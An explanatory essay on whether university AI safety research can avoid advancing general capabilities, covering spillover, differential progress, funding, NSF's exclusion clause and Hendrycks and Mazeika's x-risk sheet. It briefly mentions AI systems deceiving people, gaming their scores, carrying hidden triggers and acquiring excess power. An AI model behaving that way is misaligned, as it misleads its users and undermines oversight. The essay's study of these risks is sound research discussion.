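# Can university AI safety research be kept separate from capability research?

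## Safety research, general capabilities and spillover between them

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and capability research is meant to make them able to do more. Some safety researchers, many of them in university groups, try to publish only work that makes AI safer without helping anyone build a more capable system. Does such work exist, and can researchers recognize it before they publish, since they can't take a method back afterward?

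Separating safety research from capability research makes sense only if more capable systems are not automatically safer. Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) that greater capability makes systems safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. A language model that reasons better gives fewer harmful answers by mistake, but it may also be better at deceiving people. A system that is better at optimising is also better at gaming whatever score its designers chose. Hendrycks concludes that capability gains may be bad for safety overall and may bring catastrophic risks sooner. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has much less reason to keep the two kinds of research separate.

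On paper, safety research and capability research look easy to tell apart. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how to divide computing power between research and customers, defines capability research as training stronger models and testing better methods, and safety research as making those models less likely to cause harm. Its reference case gives 50 percent of the computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes the two by what researchers have to prove. Mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, and it optimises average performance. Alignment research, which tries to make systems behave as people intend, has to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by a hostile user who is trying hard. On that view, a safety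 researcher learns more from the 0.1 percent of cases a system fails than from its benchmark score of 99.9 percent.

Both definitions sort research by its purpose or its standard of proof. Under either one, a single method can serve both safety and capabilities, which makes the two hard to keep separate.

### How developers train and test a model

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers. A language model is usually first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of examples or human judgements, so that it follows instructions and refuses certain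 requests. Much safety research is done at this later stage, on the same parameters that hold the model's abilities.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The classic benchmark for image recognition is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A model's score is the share of photographs it labels correctly. Safety researchers also have benchmarks, such as those for anomaly detection, where a model has to flag inputs unlike its training data.

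Researchers who cannot afford to train a large model themselves can work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and change. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A method that a university group develops on an open-weight model may therefore be useful almost immediately to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

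Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully check themselves. For example, if a model writes a program too long for any reviewer to read, a second model could point out suspect passages. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the term to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper that turned philosophers' worries about advanced AI into a technical agenda. That agenda's five problems included scalable oversight and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score should measure. Work on scalable oversight can advance both safety and capabilities, since a supervisor who catches more errors can also train a more competent model.

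### What counts as a general capability

General capabilities are abilities that help a system across many tasks. Hendrycks explains them by how improvements on one task carry over to others. Work that raises accuracy on ImageNet often improves other image tasks too, such as video understanding, and a language model that becomes better at predicting the next word also becomes better at answering questions and completing code. Language models' scores on subjects as different as philosophy, mathematics and biology correlate at above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is good evidence that something general underlies the scores, so a researcher who improves one important ability should expect to have improved others.

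Writers in the field disagree about what counts as a general capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes general capabilities fairly narrowly, as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and the ability to make sequences of decisions in typical environments. The word "typical" matters because, under the no free lunch theorem, no learning method beats the others when averaged over every mathematically definable task. "General" can therefore only mean general over the sort of task people care about. The textbook's list is longer and includes planning, doing research, compressing data, executing instructions and recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design.

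Safety researchers drew up a still wider list in 2022. It includes all of these, as well as prediction, classification, efficiency, scalability, informativeness, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. It leaves out little besides specialised applications such as climate modelling. Helpfulness causes the most difficulty, because many people would say that a safe assistant must, among other things, grasp what its user wants and do it. On the 2022 list, a method that achieves this has raised general capabilities. Efficiency causes a similar problem, because a technique that makes a safety monitor cheaper to run counts as a capability gain if it also makes other models cheaper to run. The answer to the researcher's question therefore depends partly on which list she starts from, and a method that leaves general capabilities unchanged on the narrow account can raise them on the wide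 one.

None of the lists includes commercial value. A model that customers trust will sell better, and the revenue may fund the next, stronger model, but the definition does not cover this kind of gain.

### Spillover

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Research is the standard example of a positive externality. Whoever pays for a discovery cannot keep all of its value, so private firms do too little research and governments support it with grants.

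*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies standard economic reasoning to AI safety and suggests that spillovers and high upfront costs leave exploratory safety research undersupplied. In the debate about capabilities, the concern is that spillovers do harm, because others can use the results of safety research to build more capable systems.

Hendrycks and Mazeika define spillover, which they call a capabilities externality, using three hypothetical models. A researcher starts with model A and tries to raise its score on a safety measure. She might produce model B, which is safer than A but otherwise no more capable, or model C, which improves on both the safety measure and general capabilities. The capability gain in C is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not call capabilities bad in themselves, and they say only that C's effect on overall safety is less clear than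 B's. Their definition sets no minimum size, so even a trivial gain counts, though whether small gains matter is a separate dispute.

Capability research can also benefit safety. Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting one part of it from another, can raise accuracy and reduce the amount of data a model needs. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that it can also improve several measures of robustness and monitoring, both of which they class as safety goals. A rising safety score alone is therefore poor evidence that anybody has done safety research, since general capability improvements might have raised it.

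### Differential progress

The idea of "differential technological development" predates the current debate and did not begin with AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to ban, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. He considered a development that helps attackers and defenders equally to be neutral for security, at least in the ordinary case.

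Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, later compressed the principle to "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." He offers a counterfactual to show what timing can do. Nothing obvious required long sea voyages to come before vaccines, and had vaccines come first, the Americas could have escaped the massive pandemics that followed European contact. (Sandberg credits the concept to a work of Bostrom's from 2014, but the 2002 paper already has both the term and the argument.)

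In the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting, which is somewhat at odds with how safety researchers now use the paper. He granted that superintelligence had dangers of its own, but thought that humanity would have to face them at some point anyway and that developing it early could help with the other risks. The principle itself therefore does not settle whether to hasten or delay AI capability. Hendrycks and others make that judgement separately when they apply the principle within AI to distinguish safety methods from general capabilities.

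Applying the principle to AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved without that research. They use image models as an example. Among ordinary models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. If a researcher improves detection only by raising accuracy, the next general-purpose model would have brought the same gain without her work. She meets the standard if she improves detection at the same level of accuracy, because the general trend would not have produced that gain.

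Differential safety progress can be measured separately from spillover. Let c be a model's capability score and s its safety score, and let f(c) be the safety score that ordinary models of capability c reach. Suppose a method moves a model from (c₀, s₀) to (c₁, s₁). The spillover is the gain in capability, c₁ − c₀. The differential safety progress is (s₁ − s₀) − (f(c₁) − f(c₀)), the gain in safety beyond what the rise in capability would have brought anyway. For example, suppose the safety score rises from 70 to 80 and the capability score from 60 to 65, and ordinary models gain 4 points of safety over the same rise in capability. The method then shows 6 points of differential progress and 5 points of spillover. That result would satisfy a researcher who wants safety to gain on capability, but not one who has promised not to advance capabilities at all. Much of the disagreement over particular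 methods comes from people applying different standards.

### Separate by aim, by measured effect or by later use

The claim that safety research is separate from capability research can mean at least three different things.

Calling a project safety research can be a claim about what the researchers intended. A company that reserves 5 percent of its computing power for safety sorts its projects this way, and so does a funder who asks applicants about their motives. Sorting by aim is practical because researchers know their aims before they begin. But aim is a weak guide to consequences. The people who developed self-supervised learning mostly wanted better performance, and safety scores rose as well. A team that aims at safety can produce a method that only moves models up the existing trend, and its results will look just like those of a capability team.

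Researchers can also judge separation by testing a model with and without a method and comparing its capability scores. Hendrycks urges researchers to run such tests because the effect "is often not obvious beforehand". *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that pays only for projects whose measured correlation with general capabilities stays below a threshold. (Arthur Pigou was the economist who proposed taxes on externalities.) The amount of leakage the fund tolerates shrinks as the remaining safety gap grows. The paper concedes that there is no canonical way to distinguish capability from alignment work, and cites interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as research that serves both. The correlation it uses comes from a study of benchmarks across many models, and it is not clear how one would compute it for a single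 grant before the work exists. Measurement can warn a researcher before she publishes, but usually not before she has done the work, and it covers only the tests she chose to run.

Researchers presumably care most about later use, meaning what other people build on their work, and they have the least control over it. Hendrycks notes that discoveries on narrow problems can have much wider effects than the researchers planned. Even years afterwards, the evidence is hard to interpret, because a company that adopted a published method might otherwise have found it on its own six months later.

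Suppose a team trains a language model to look up facts in an external database so that it makes fewer false statements. This is safety research by aim. The team checks for spillover with a mathematics test and a coding test, neither of which requires looking anything up. Neither score changes, so the work has no measured spillover on those tests. A year later, a company connects the same lookup to a system that carries out long research tasks, and the system gets further with them than before. Although this example is hypothetical, Hendrycks gives models of this type as a case of spillover, because access to a database may give them more knowledge or let them reason over longer periods. A test of general knowledge might have revealed part of the gain before publication, but the team could not have tested the company's research system, which had not been built yet.

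## How university safety groups work and what their funders require

A university safety group is usually one professor with a few doctoral students and postdocs, whose stated subject is AI safety. Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs one at MIT, the Algorithmic Alignment Group. He describes its work as interpreting what goes on inside AI systems, learning robustly from human feedback, and designing the social structures needed to oversee them. David Krueger led a group at Cambridge before he moved to the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In his profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, he says the primary goal of his work is "to increase AI existential safety", which means lowering the risk that AI destroys humanity.

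These statements declare aims but leave the choice of topics open. Krueger's former page at the University of Cambridge lists reward gaming among his interests, but also how deep learning systems learn and generalize, which would interest anyone trying to build a stronger model. *Research*, the publication list of MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, ranges from copyright law to game theory. It includes a 2025 paper titled "Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment", so the overlap is explicit in at least that case.

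### From topic to paper

Doctoral students often get their topic from their adviser, and chance plays a part. At a panel hosted by MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), Hadfield-Menell recalled how he came to the field around 2014. His adviser came back one day and described alignment as an interesting problem. The other students already had thesis topics, so he took it. Hadfield-Menell's own students now apply through MIT's ordinary admissions process for doctorates in computer science.

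The professor raises money for stipends and computing, mostly from grants that last a few years. Because a group depends so heavily on one person, it can shrink quickly. Krueger, who founded a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, is on leave in 2026 and is not taking new students.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each of which takes submissions once a year. A student typically works towards the next deadline and posts the paper online as a preprint at about the time she submits it, before peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the non-profit Apollo Research, complains in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that people have usually seen the big papers on social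 media before the conference opens. Peer review therefore comes too late to stop a spillover. The adviser and the student would have to ask whether a method would help to build more capable systems, probably in the weeks before a deadline, when they have the least time.

Limited computing power restricts which projects university groups can take on. *David Krueger*, a 2021 record of a $200,000 grant, describes Krueger's Cambridge group as having fewer than two GPUs (the processors on which researchers train models) per member, none of them state of the art. According to Transformer, a frontier model in 2025 needs more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing. University groups have bought better hardware since 2021, but a grant can't close a gap that large.

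The groups work on models trained by others. With a closed model, they can usually only send questions and read the answers. That is enough to look for harmful outputs, but most work on a model's internal states and most changes to its parameters require open-weight models. Hadfield-Menell's group has written about the limits of query access, in "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", and about the risks of releasing weights. At the MIT panel, Hadfield-Menell was pleased by early results on models that resist harmful modification after release, partly because he thought the safety community had turned against openness too quickly.

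He was less pleased with academics' ambitions, saying that they hardly touch pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, except to show that they can do it. If pre-training turns out to be the easiest place to change a model's behaviour reliably, this neglect is a real problem for safety. He suggested that academics plan shared training runs the way scientists plan a space probe, negotiating in advance what goes on board so that one expensive launch can answer many questions. The proposal is sensible, but it would be hard to carry out without doing capability research. A consortium that regularly trains models at many sizes will learn a good deal about how to train models well, and it would presumably publish that along with its other findings.

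Limited computing power has mixed effects on spillover into capability research. A group with a few dozen GPUs will not advance general capabilities by training a bigger model than anyone else. But it has good reason to look for methods that need little computing power or data and work on modest-sized models. Others can most easily adopt these methods, and broader lists of general capabilities include efficiency.

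Many of the researchers leave for industry too. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Krueger says there that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. In one New York University group that works on language models, three people who finished their doctorates in 2024 went to Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, while two postdocs from the same year became assistant professors. This group is only one example, and it doesn't work purely on safety. But a graduate who joins a frontier developer takes what she learned with her, including whatever she and her adviser decided to leave out of their papers.

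### Why a group can rarely keep a result private

A student needs a thesis to graduate, and universities normally make theses public. Postdocs need papers to become professors, and assistant professors need them to get tenure, so withholding a paper can also hurt its co-authors' careers. Suppose a group finds after two years that its new training method makes models safer but also makes them learn faster. Withholding the paper may keep the student from graduating or delay her by at least a year, while the benefit would be spread across the world and impossible to measure.

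University rules also favour open publication. MIT's *Policies and Procedures* generally exclude classified research on campus and research whose results the university needs outside permission to publish. Stanford has a similar rule against research programmes that require secrecy. The universities' main reason is academic freedom, but export law gives them another. The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, and they treat showing such technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. They exempt technology and software that come out of "fundamental research", which is roughly scientific or engineering research that the researchers intend, and are free, to publish. A sponsor may review a paper before publication to protect a patent or its own confidential information. If the sponsor can veto publication,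 the exemption may lapse, and a professor working with controlled technology might then need a licence before discussing it with some of her foreign students.

The principle predates the current interest in AI. In 1985, a presidential directive, National Security Decision Directive 189, made it US policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify what it needs to protect.

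None of these rules forces a professor to publish a particular finding, and no regulation stops her from abandoning a project or describing an experiment without releasing the code. But she can't easily promise a funder secrecy or build a group around unpublished work. A university group's main chance to prevent spillover is therefore when it chooses a project, which is also when it knows least about the project's effects.

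Companies, by contrast, can hold back safety results, though not necessarily to avoid spillover into capability research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. A company that withholds a result can also keep using it internally.

### How many safety papers there are

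Until recently, safety groups produced so few papers that their spillovers would have been hard to notice. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 34 safety papers accepted in 2020 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and 1,282 in 2025. Total accepted papers grew from 6,946 to 20,160 over the same period, so safety's share rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. Safety papers grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580.

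Silva mainly wanted to know whether safety research deals with racial harm, and found that it hardly does. Counting the safety papers was a step towards that answer. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 69,290 papers and picked out 3,172 that might be about safety. On a second pass, it kept the 2,182 in which safety was a main purpose or an equal one. Silva defined safety narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Papers on the reliability of narrower systems went into a separate class.

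To check the labels, Silva had another model label samples again. The two models agreed almost completely about which papers deserved a closer look. They agreed less well, 85 percent of the time, about whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. That is 0.46 on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A human reader sided with the original label in 29 of the 34 disagreements on that question. The exact figure for any year is therefore somewhat uncertain, but the growth is well supported because the larger set of candidates from the initial screening follows the same curve.

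A different definition of AI safety takes in quite different work. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 for papers on AI or machine learning with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and kept 383 after reading them. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that perform badly when some of their training labels are wrong. Silva would have classed much of this work as reliability. Safety is also hard to distinguish from ordinary accuracy in this work.

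Neither count is limited to university papers, because company researchers publish at the same conferences, often together with academics. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety outputs from OpenAI, 14 from Google DeepMind and 21 from Anthropic, although some of these are blog posts or policy documents. It estimates that more than 500 people, mainly in companies' post-training teams, work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its output. For unlearning, the removal of specified knowledge from a trained model, the estimate is 10 to 50. These numbers are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, but they suggest that a university group working on preference learning shares its subject with the teams that turn raw models into products, and that far fewer people work on unlearning.

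The papers' subjects matter more to the question of separation than their number does. Silva counts 2,182 safety papers, of which 761 are about interpretability and 398 about alignment training, together 53 percent. Both subjects involve understanding or changing how a capable model works, and researchers disagree about how much either spills over into capability research. Another 422 papers are about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its failures.

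### What private funders pay for

Somebody has to pay for all this, and for work on advanced AI it has often been private donors. According to Transformer, federal agencies have had a limited appetite for alignment research. The largest of the donors it describes is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, which has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups concerned with what it calls transformative AI, universities among them. (It is also the main funder of Transformer.)

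The grants to Krueger and Hadfield-Menell show how such funders explain their choices. The record of Krueger's 2021 grant, *David Krueger*, gives two reasons for the award, that a professor with a safety laboratory could train a steady supply of new safety researchers and that more laboratories mean a better chance of important breakthroughs. The foundation Schmidt Sciences made Hadfield-Menell an early career fellow in 2022 and filed his work under the "hard problem" of alignment (Schmidt Sciences, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*). It also supports Krueger through the Science of Trustworthy AI programme (Schmidt Sciences, *David Krueger*).

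All of these descriptions sort research by aim or subject, which is reasonable when a field has few people and the funder wants more. The supply of trained researchers and the chance of a breakthrough are good reasons to fund a group, but they don't show whether its methods or graduates will also help somebody build a more capable system. A funder who cares about that has to ask about it separately.

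### The National Science Foundation's exclusion clause

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the country's academic computer science. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for research on systems with machine learning components, from medical software to self-driving cars, that developers could show to be safe with rigorous evidence. Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures, were partners in the programme and could observe the reviews, but NSF ran the reviews and made the decisions.

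The plan was to spend $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, with about nine awards a year. Smaller "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over up to three years, and larger "Synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over up to four. Five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards at the maximum would total the $10 million planned for each year. These are large sums for an academic group. Even a Foundation award could be four times what Krueger received for computing in 2021.

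NSF excluded several kinds of work, including research on securing systems against adversaries. It also excluded proposals that improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety", and gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a metric. Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed a similar test for individual papers the year before.

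For a car that uses a camera to detect pedestrians, a proposal to train a more accurate detector is out of scope. It would probably prevent some collisions, but only by making the detector better at its ordinary job. A proposal to build a monitor that flags camera images unlike the training data, and slows the car down, is in scope even if the detector becomes no more accurate.

The clause would have excluded a fair amount of what researchers publish as safety work. Some of the papers on noise and outliers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed are about classifiers that have low accuracy on messy data. A proposal to raise that accuracy would have had to explain why the work was more than a performance improvement.

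Safety and capability are harder to separate in interpretability research. NSF's summary of the programme also said that safety may require methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models, and for "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". Suppose a third team finds the internal feature that makes the pedestrian detector mistake cyclists for signposts, and edits it. Fewer cyclists get hurt, but the detector also scores higher on the standard test, and the editing technique works on any similar network, whatever its purpose. NSF appears to invite this work while also coming close to excluding it.

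One can reconcile the two passages. The passage about internal logic concerns better performance as something safety may require, while the exclusion concerns proposals in which safety is a by-product of better performance. On this reading, the third team is in scope because it set out to remove a dangerous error and got a higher score as a result. But the decision then depends again on the team's aim, and a team that mainly wanted the higher score could write nearly the same proposal.

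Safety researchers disagreed about the wording as soon as NSF announced the programme. Some read the clause as excluding all research with high capabilities externalities. Others objected that it excludes only work that makes a system safer merely by making it more competent on standard measures. They noted that the clause would still allow a project that improved a model's situational awareness (its grasp of what it is and its circumstances) or produced insights more useful for capabilities than for safety.

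The narrower reading is better, as the distinction between spillover and differential safety progress shows. The clause concerns where a gain in safety comes from. It excludes a method if most of the gain, s₁ − s₀, would have come from the rise in capability alone, f(c₁) − f(c₀). It doesn't limit the rise in capability, c₁ − c₀. The method in the earlier numerical example would be in scope, since the rise in capability accounted for only 4 of its 10 points of safety. It would still be in scope if capability had risen by 20 points instead of 5, as long as that rise didn't account for most of the gain in safety. The clause requires differential progress, so it is little help to a researcher who has promised not to advance capabilities at all.

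### How NSF could apply the clause

Reviewers had to judge all this from a project description of at most 15 pages. NSF required it to include sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the validation. Validation meant showing that the proposed techniques achieve their safety guarantees, and for the larger projects it had to include experiments on an actual system. None of these sections had to compare general capabilities with and without the method. Applicants could not have had results at that stage, but NSF could have asked them to plan the comparison, as it asked them to plan the safety validation.

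Other parts of the solicitation make safety research harder to separate from capability research. NSF wanted methods that go beyond specific problems and apply to state-of-the-art learning systems, with attention to whether they scale. A safety method needs these qualities to be of much use, but they also make it easier to use for other purposes. Reviewers also had to apply the criteria NSF uses for every grant, which list partnerships with industry and the economic competitiveness of the United States among the desirable "broader impacts" of research. A spillover that helped an American company build a better model could therefore count in a proposal's favour. The results were also to be public. Applicants had to submit a data management plan, and grantees have to write a report on their outcomes for general readers, which NSF posts on its website.

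NSF announced awards of $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. Most concern robots, vehicles, power grids or the control of other autonomous systems. Only two, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, deal mainly with generative AI, the kind of system that frontier developers sell. This mix of topics probably did more than the exclusion clause to limit spillover into frontier models, since a proof that a power grid remains stable under rare conditions is little help in training a chatbot.

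The University of Wisconsin-Madison received an award for algorithms that help a system in the open world detect data unlike its training data. The aim is clearly safety. Whether the work satisfies the clause depends on how the algorithms improve detection, because more accurate image models already tend to be better at it. If the Wisconsin team improved detection by training a more accurate classifier, the work would be the kind NSF wanted to exclude. If detection improves while accuracy stays the same, the work is in scope. The reference to new "safety-aware" algorithms in NSF's summary suggests the latter, and the team could check with an ordinary accuracy test. Later use in capability research is harder to rule out, since a detector of unfamiliar data might also help a developer choose new training examples.

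The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina received an award for a design called "Data-enabled Simplex". In control engineering, a Simplex design pairs a powerful but unproven controller with a simple, trusted one that takes over near danger. The "guaranteed tubes" in the project's title are presumably bounds around a planned path that the system provably does not leave. Almost anyone would call this safety research. But according to NSF's summary, the project also aims to let autonomous systems learn and adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles. Coping with unknown obstacles makes a vehicle both safer and better at driving, and most lists of general capabilities include learning from new conditions.

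The clause doesn't exclude the project, because avoiding obstacles is hardly a measure "unrelated to safety". Nor should it have, if the aim was safer vehicles. Yet the two awards differ in the respect that worries people who want to avoid spillover. At Wisconsin the safety gain could in principle come with no gain in capability at all, whereas at Illinois and South Carolina part of the gain in safety seems to consist of better learning. Both pass. (The summaries are two or three lines long, and the full proposals might change this judgement.)

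NSF has since archived the solicitation, which set only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and planned funding for two fiscal years. Its archiving therefore doesn't necessarily mean that NSF cancelled the programme early or considered it a failure. The larger grants run for up to four years, so some of the research may still be going on.

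## Hendrycks and Mazeika's test for single papers

NSF's reviewers had to judge proposals before anyone had results. The test Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022 applies later, when a researcher has a working method and is writing it up. She measures how much the method improves its safety goal, such as detecting anomalies, and checks whether it also raises a measure of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet or scores in Atari games. She can then use both results to show that the method improved safety relative to capabilities. A more cautious researcher would also show that capabilities hardly changed.

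Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who had given feedback on the paper, argued for the same rule in a series of online posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. The posts were written for people already worried about existential risk from AI and apply the rule to about a dozen research areas. The paper was written for machine learning researchers in general and includes a form for them to fill in.

### The trend line for anomaly detection

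The main example is anomaly detection in image classifiers. A classifier trained only on animals and vehicles will still put a chest X-ray into one of its categories unless an anomaly detector flags it. A simple detector checks the classifier's confidence, which tends to be lower on unfamiliar images.

Researchers usually measure detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The detector gives every picture a score for how strange it looks, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous picture has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A detector that guesses gets 50 percent and a perfect one gets 100 percent. The measure is convenient for comparing models because it doesn't depend on what score an operator chooses as the threshold for an alarm.

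Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted AUROC for anomaly detection against ImageNet accuracy for ordinary classifiers. Extended to 100 percent accuracy, the trend line reaches an AUROC of only about 88 percent. At that level, a classifier that never mislabelled an ordinary photograph would still misrank about one in eight pairs of anomalous and ordinary images. Better detection requires methods that help a model detect more anomalies at the same accuracy. This is possible, since some models in the plot lie above the trend line.

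The earlier formula for differential progress becomes simpler when the model starts on the trend line, so that s₀ = f(c₀):

differential gain = s₁ − f(c₁)

The gain is the new model's safety score minus the score the trend line predicts for a model of its capability. To calculate it, the researcher needs only the trend line and the new model's safety and capability scores.

Suppose the line is f(c) = 88 − 0.6 × (100 − c). (All the numbers in this example except the 88 are invented.) A classifier with 75 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 73 lies on the line. One team trains it on far more photographs, which raises its accuracy to 90 percent and its AUROC to 82. The line also gives 82 at that accuracy, so the differential gain is zero and the method fails the test, even though detection improved by 9 points. Another team keeps the original classifier and finds a better way to compute the strangeness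 score from its outputs. The AUROC rises to 80 while accuracy stays at 75 percent, where the line gives 73, so the differential gain is 7 points and the method passes.

The test favors the second team, even though the first team ended up with the better detector, because more accurate classifiers were coming anyway. If the second team's score also works on those classifiers, the world gets both improvements.

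### Why the aim is not to make models weaker

Used alone, the formula can give a positive differential gain to work that makes a detector worse. If a third team damaged the same classifier, lowering its accuracy to 60 percent and its AUROC to 70, the team would have a differential gain of 6 points, because the line predicts an AUROC of 64 at that accuracy. The first measurement rules this out, since the safety score itself has to improve.

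A method that improves safety but lowers capability can pass the test. Hendrycks and Mazeika still don't recommend aiming for this tradeoff, mainly because developers are less likely to use a method that makes their product worse. They regard a large loss of capability as evidence that companies won't adopt the method unless regulation forces them to. In image recognition, for example, adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and most practical systems do without it. Hendrycks and Woodside expect the same difficulty with models that avoid acquiring more power than they need, and question whether any military would want one.

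Hendrycks and Mazeika also expect humanity to need greater capabilities eventually, and they would like safety researchers to work alongside capability researchers, much as security engineers work with other software engineers. The ideal method under their rule therefore leaves capability roughly unchanged.

### The x-risk sheet, filled in for one paper

The form, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call an x-risk sheet, has 15 questions, and researchers can add it to a paper as an appendix. The first eight questions cover how the work might reduce existential risk, the next six cover spillover, and the last covers anything else. Of the six on spillover, two need a written answer and four have a box to tick. A tick is evidence against the work, but never decisive.

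One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples is "Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure", a 2019 paper they wrote with Thomas Dietterich. Its method trains a detector on many varied, real outliers, which makes the detector better at spotting kinds of anomaly it has never seen. They filled in the sheet as follows.

Question 9 in Hendrycks and Mazeika's test is how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. For a paper on anomaly detection, they answer that it introduces no fundamentally new machine learning technique, and that anomaly detection is a specialised task with little effect on general capabilities.

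Question 10 asks researchers to argue against their own work by naming a way in which it speeds up capabilities or brings existential risk closer. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that totalitarian governments could use anomaly detectors to entrench themselves, and that anomaly detection might improve active learning, in which a developer labels fewer examples by choosing those where the model's predictions are least certain. If active learning turned out to be very powerful, the paper would have helped capability research.

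Question 11 is whether the work advances tasks that capability researchers usually work on. They leave the box empty.

Question 12 is whether the work helps with any item on a long list of general goals, essentially the broad 2022 list of general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika leave this box unchecked too, which is debatable given what they wrote about active learning. They argue that anomaly detection and active learning have had little to do with each other so far. Anomaly detection also looks for things nobody anticipated, whereas active learning helps a model with things it already partly understands.

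Question 13 is whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in humans. If clever people are much better at a task, improving a model at that task may simply mean making it cleverer. Here they tick the box and note that people differ in how well they spot anomalies.

Question 14 is whether the safety gain accompanies or results from an advance in capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika leave it blank. They think nobody needs to advance capabilities for the sake of safety, since rapid progress in machine learning has already given safety researchers plenty to work on.

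The paper does well on the test, with one of four boxes ticked, and that result seems right. But none of the answers includes a measurement. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring capability with and without the method, yet under their guidance for question 9, researchers can simply argue that the work has no appreciable spillover. The researchers also assess their own work. Only question 10 gives them much reason to consider how other people might later use the method, and they can only guess at that.

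The other four examples are about adversarial training, moral behaviour in text games, hidden triggers in neural networks, and a theorem on power-seeking. Across the five sheets, Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked one of the 20 spillover boxes. They don't include a sheet for a paper that fails, so the examples don't show researchers how much spillover is too much.

To finish their text game experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers modified a popular software library so that the language model GPT-2 produced text faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede under question 10 of the sheet for this work that the change contributes to capability research. They leave the efficiency box in question 12 empty, however, because the change was a minor part of the work and other tools already gave similar speedups. That judgement is sensible, but it is more lenient than their definition of spillover, which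 has no minimum size. A capability researcher could also excuse much of her own work by pointing out that similar tools exist.

### Verdicts on whole areas of research

Hendrycks and Woodside consider anomaly detection one of the areas where spillover is easiest to avoid. Most researchers in the area try to get a better anomaly score from a model that has already been trained. Others change the model's internal representations, but in ways that do little to improve its general capabilities.

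Research on learning people's preferences about tasks fails the test. A typical project shows people two summaries of the same text, asks which is better, and trains the model to produce summaries like the ones they chose. Hendrycks and Woodside write that "humans prefer smarter models", so a model that learns to please its judges also learns to do the task better. They suggest teaching models more lasting values, such as wellbeing, impartiality and the importance of keeping promises. These contain much less information about how to write a good summary or a working program.

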